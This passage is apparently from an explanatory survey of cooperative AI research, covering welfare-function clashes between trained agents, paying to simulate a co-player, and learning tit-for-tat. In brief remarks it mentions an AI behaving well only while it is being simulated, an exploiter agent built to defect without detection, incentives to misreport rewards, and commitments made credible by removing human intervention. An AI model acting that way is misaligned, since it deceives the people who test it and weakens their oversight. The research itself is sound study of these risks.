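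Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping humans in the loop in high-stakes settings and developing commitments that agents can renegotiate when circumstances change. But they acknowledge that some commitments are credible only because no human can intervene, so actors who want credibility have a reason to delegate to machines.

### Cooperative policies that clash

Agents can also conflict even when both want to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious goal, but many games have several good outcomes that the agents rank differently. A simple example is an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one.

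| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the game repeats, the players could always choose Bach, which gives the highest total reward, or always choose Stravinsky, which gives them equal rewards. They could also alternate, which gives them average rewards of 3 and 1.5 and maximises the product of those averages. Each choice follows from a defensible welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for everyone.

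In the 2021 working draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained LOLA agents on the repeated game in 40 separate runs. Agents from the same run earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, and most pairs ended up close to one of the three outcomes above. Agents from different runs earned only 1.30 and 0.70 when they met. Each had learned to reciprocate, but many had done so around different outcomes and therefore treated the other's cooperation as a deviation. Agents from separate runs did not have this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

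The second experiment used approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish, and switches to the punishing policy when it detects defection. Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions, the total reward and a version that penalises inequality. The table shows average rewards for agents from separate training runs.

| Welfare functions | Player 1 | Player 2 |
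|---|---|---|
| Both use total reward | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both penalise inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, one agent keeps choosing Bach and the other Stravinsky, and neither ever gets anything.

The follow-up *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested amTFT agents in a grid world where they collect coins. The agents sometimes mistook a co-player's moves for defection, and punished them, when the moves served a different but impartial welfare function. The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If the co-player seems to be following a different function from the agent's own, the agent draws again from its set before it considers punishment. With this change, agents playing Bach or Stravinsky failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

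The earlier draft measured the disadvantage of this flexibility with a simple protocol. Both agents announce which welfare functions they accept, and if the sets overlap, they follow one function drawn at random from the overlap. In the table, a "stubborn" agent accepts only the function that favours itself.

| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
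| Player 1 stubborn | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gains by being stubborn if the other is flexible, but both get nothing if both are stubborn. The agents have replaced one coordination problem with another, which has the structure of Chicken. A focal agent that predicts its co-player's welfare function and accommodates it will avoid the zero payoffs, but it will also give way to any co-player that refuses to accommodate it in return.

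These failures occurred in experiments, though in very small games. The agents in the 2021 paper also knew each other's rewards. Having to infer them would add a difficulty, because agents could then disagree about what the rewards are as well as about what is fair.

### Paying to simulate the other agent

Prediction can also make cooperation possible. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice is considering letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If the system cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. Alice can simulate the system beforehand for $7,000. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

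| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then trusts only a cooperator | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the third row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium, because Bobble would defect if she trusted it. With simulation, there is also an equilibrium in which they usually cooperate:

- Bobble defects with probability 0.07. A simulation then saves Alice 0.07 × 100 = 7 on average, exactly what it costs, so she is willing either to simulate or to trust blindly.
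- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly. Defection then earns Bobble 150/6 = 25, the same as cooperation, so it is willing to do either.

Alice averages 16.25 and Bobble 25, compared with 0 each if she walks out. If simulation cost 1, Bobble would defect 1 per cent of the time and Alice would average 23.75. She would still simulate 5/6 of the time, because that frequency depends on Bobble's incentive to defect, not on the cost of simulation. The old equilibrium also still exists at a cost of 7, because if Alice expects Bobble to defect with high probability, she walks out without simulating.

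Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Call a game a generalised trust game if both players would be better off with the simulated player openly committing to its best action than in any ordinary equilibrium. If simulation is cheap enough, such a game has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than every equilibrium without it. (The proof assumes that the simulator's choice between equally good replies never matters to the other player.)

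Outside such games, simulation can harm either player or both, though in a zero-sum game it can only help the simulator. It can hurt the simulator in the next game, where the simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Co-player plays Left | Co-player plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the co-player always prefers Left, so the simulator plays Down and gets 2. If the co-player expects to be simulated, it can play Right, knowing that the simulator will see this and reply with Up. This raises the co-player's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the simulator's from 2 to 1. Free simulation adds this equilibrium, which is worse for the simulator, even though simulating is optional. A subsidy large enough to make the simulator always simulate removes the better one. In Chicken, a subsidy likewise eliminates the equilibrium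 that favours the simulator, so crashes are prevented because the simulator swerves.

Being able to predict another agent can hurt both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. One partner would then protect the profits with a four-letter password. Guessing it blindly isn't worth the risk of jail, so the partnership is safe. But if the other partner can easily simulate the choice of password, it will steal the money. The partner who sets the password foresees this and declines to start the business.

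These results are all theorems that assume a simulation is perfectly reliable, available to only one player, and able to predict even the outcome of a random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops the last assumption and shows that simulation can still help in certain games that combine trust with coordination, where both players would otherwise opt out. In practice, Bobble could also hand over fake source code or change the program afterwards, and a capable system might recognise the simulation and behave well only while being simulated.

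### Learning tit-for-tat

Simulating a fixed program is not enough to predict what a learning agent will do later. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché ask which learning algorithms people should choose for agents that act on their behalf. They look for a learning equilibrium, a pair of algorithms where neither side would gain by deploying a different one. Their candidate is learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), which punishes deviations from a cooperative way of learning as tit-for-tat punishes defections.

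An L-TFT agent learns a cooperative policy from the sum of both agents' rewards and a punishment policy from the negative of the co-player's reward. After each episode of 20 rounds, it decides which to use next:

1. It fits a model in which the co-player is learning to maximise the total reward by a known method, with some unknown amount of random exploration.
2. It fits a second, flexible model that can describe any behaviour.
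3. It resamples its recent data many times and compares how well the two models explain the co-player's actions.
4. If the flexible model fits better in more than a set share q of the resamples (smoothed over recent episodes), the agent punishes for one episode. It announces the punishment, so that another L-TFT agent does not mistake it for defection.

Pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that runs L-TFT's test on its own behaviour and defects whenever it expects to pass. The exploiter eventually cooperated too, apparently because it came to expect punishment. L-TFT kept punishing a naive selfish learner, and earned low rewards itself as a result.

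In the meantime, the choice of q affects rewards. The table gives average rewards per round over the first 4,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2. The exploiter assumes it faces a test with q = 0.95.

| q used by L-TFT | With an L-TFT agent using the same q | With the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.35 |
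| 0.95 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

At 0.95, the exploiter knows the test and can sometimes defect without being detected. A more sensitive test detects these defections, but also seems to punish cooperative partners by mistake. The standard errors are as large as 0.1, so the differences between neighbouring settings in the middle column are uncertain. By the end of training, all these pairings had reached mutual cooperation.

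L-TFT has to detect deviation, so it needs a model of cooperative learning. In these experiments, the agents saw each other's rewards, and the model contained the same algorithm that a cooperative partner used. A partner that learned by a different method, or maximised a different welfare function, could be mistaken for a defector. Clifton and Riché therefore want the people who deploy such agents to agree on a welfare function beforehand. They also note that if agents have to report their rewards, each has an incentive to misreport them, which reintroduces the kind of deception that Birmpas and colleagues analyse.

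### From small games to deployed agents

The experiments with LOLA, amTFT and L-TFT in matrix games and small grid worlds show that independently trained agents can clash over how to cooperate, and that punishment can sustain cooperation when the agents agree on how to cooperate. The results on deception and simulation are proofs, while the case for commitment races is supported by argument and precedents such as Dead Hand.

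In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that agents that could make binding commitments were not yet widespread, and called for early demonstrations of the risks and benefits. They judged that reading or simulating another agent's code could in theory reduce the losses from mistrust, but that researchers had yet to study this with real-world strategic agents. As an alternative to commitment devices, they suggested giving AI agents unique identifiers so that the agents could build reputations. An agent could also gain a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from each one it carried out and escape retaliation.
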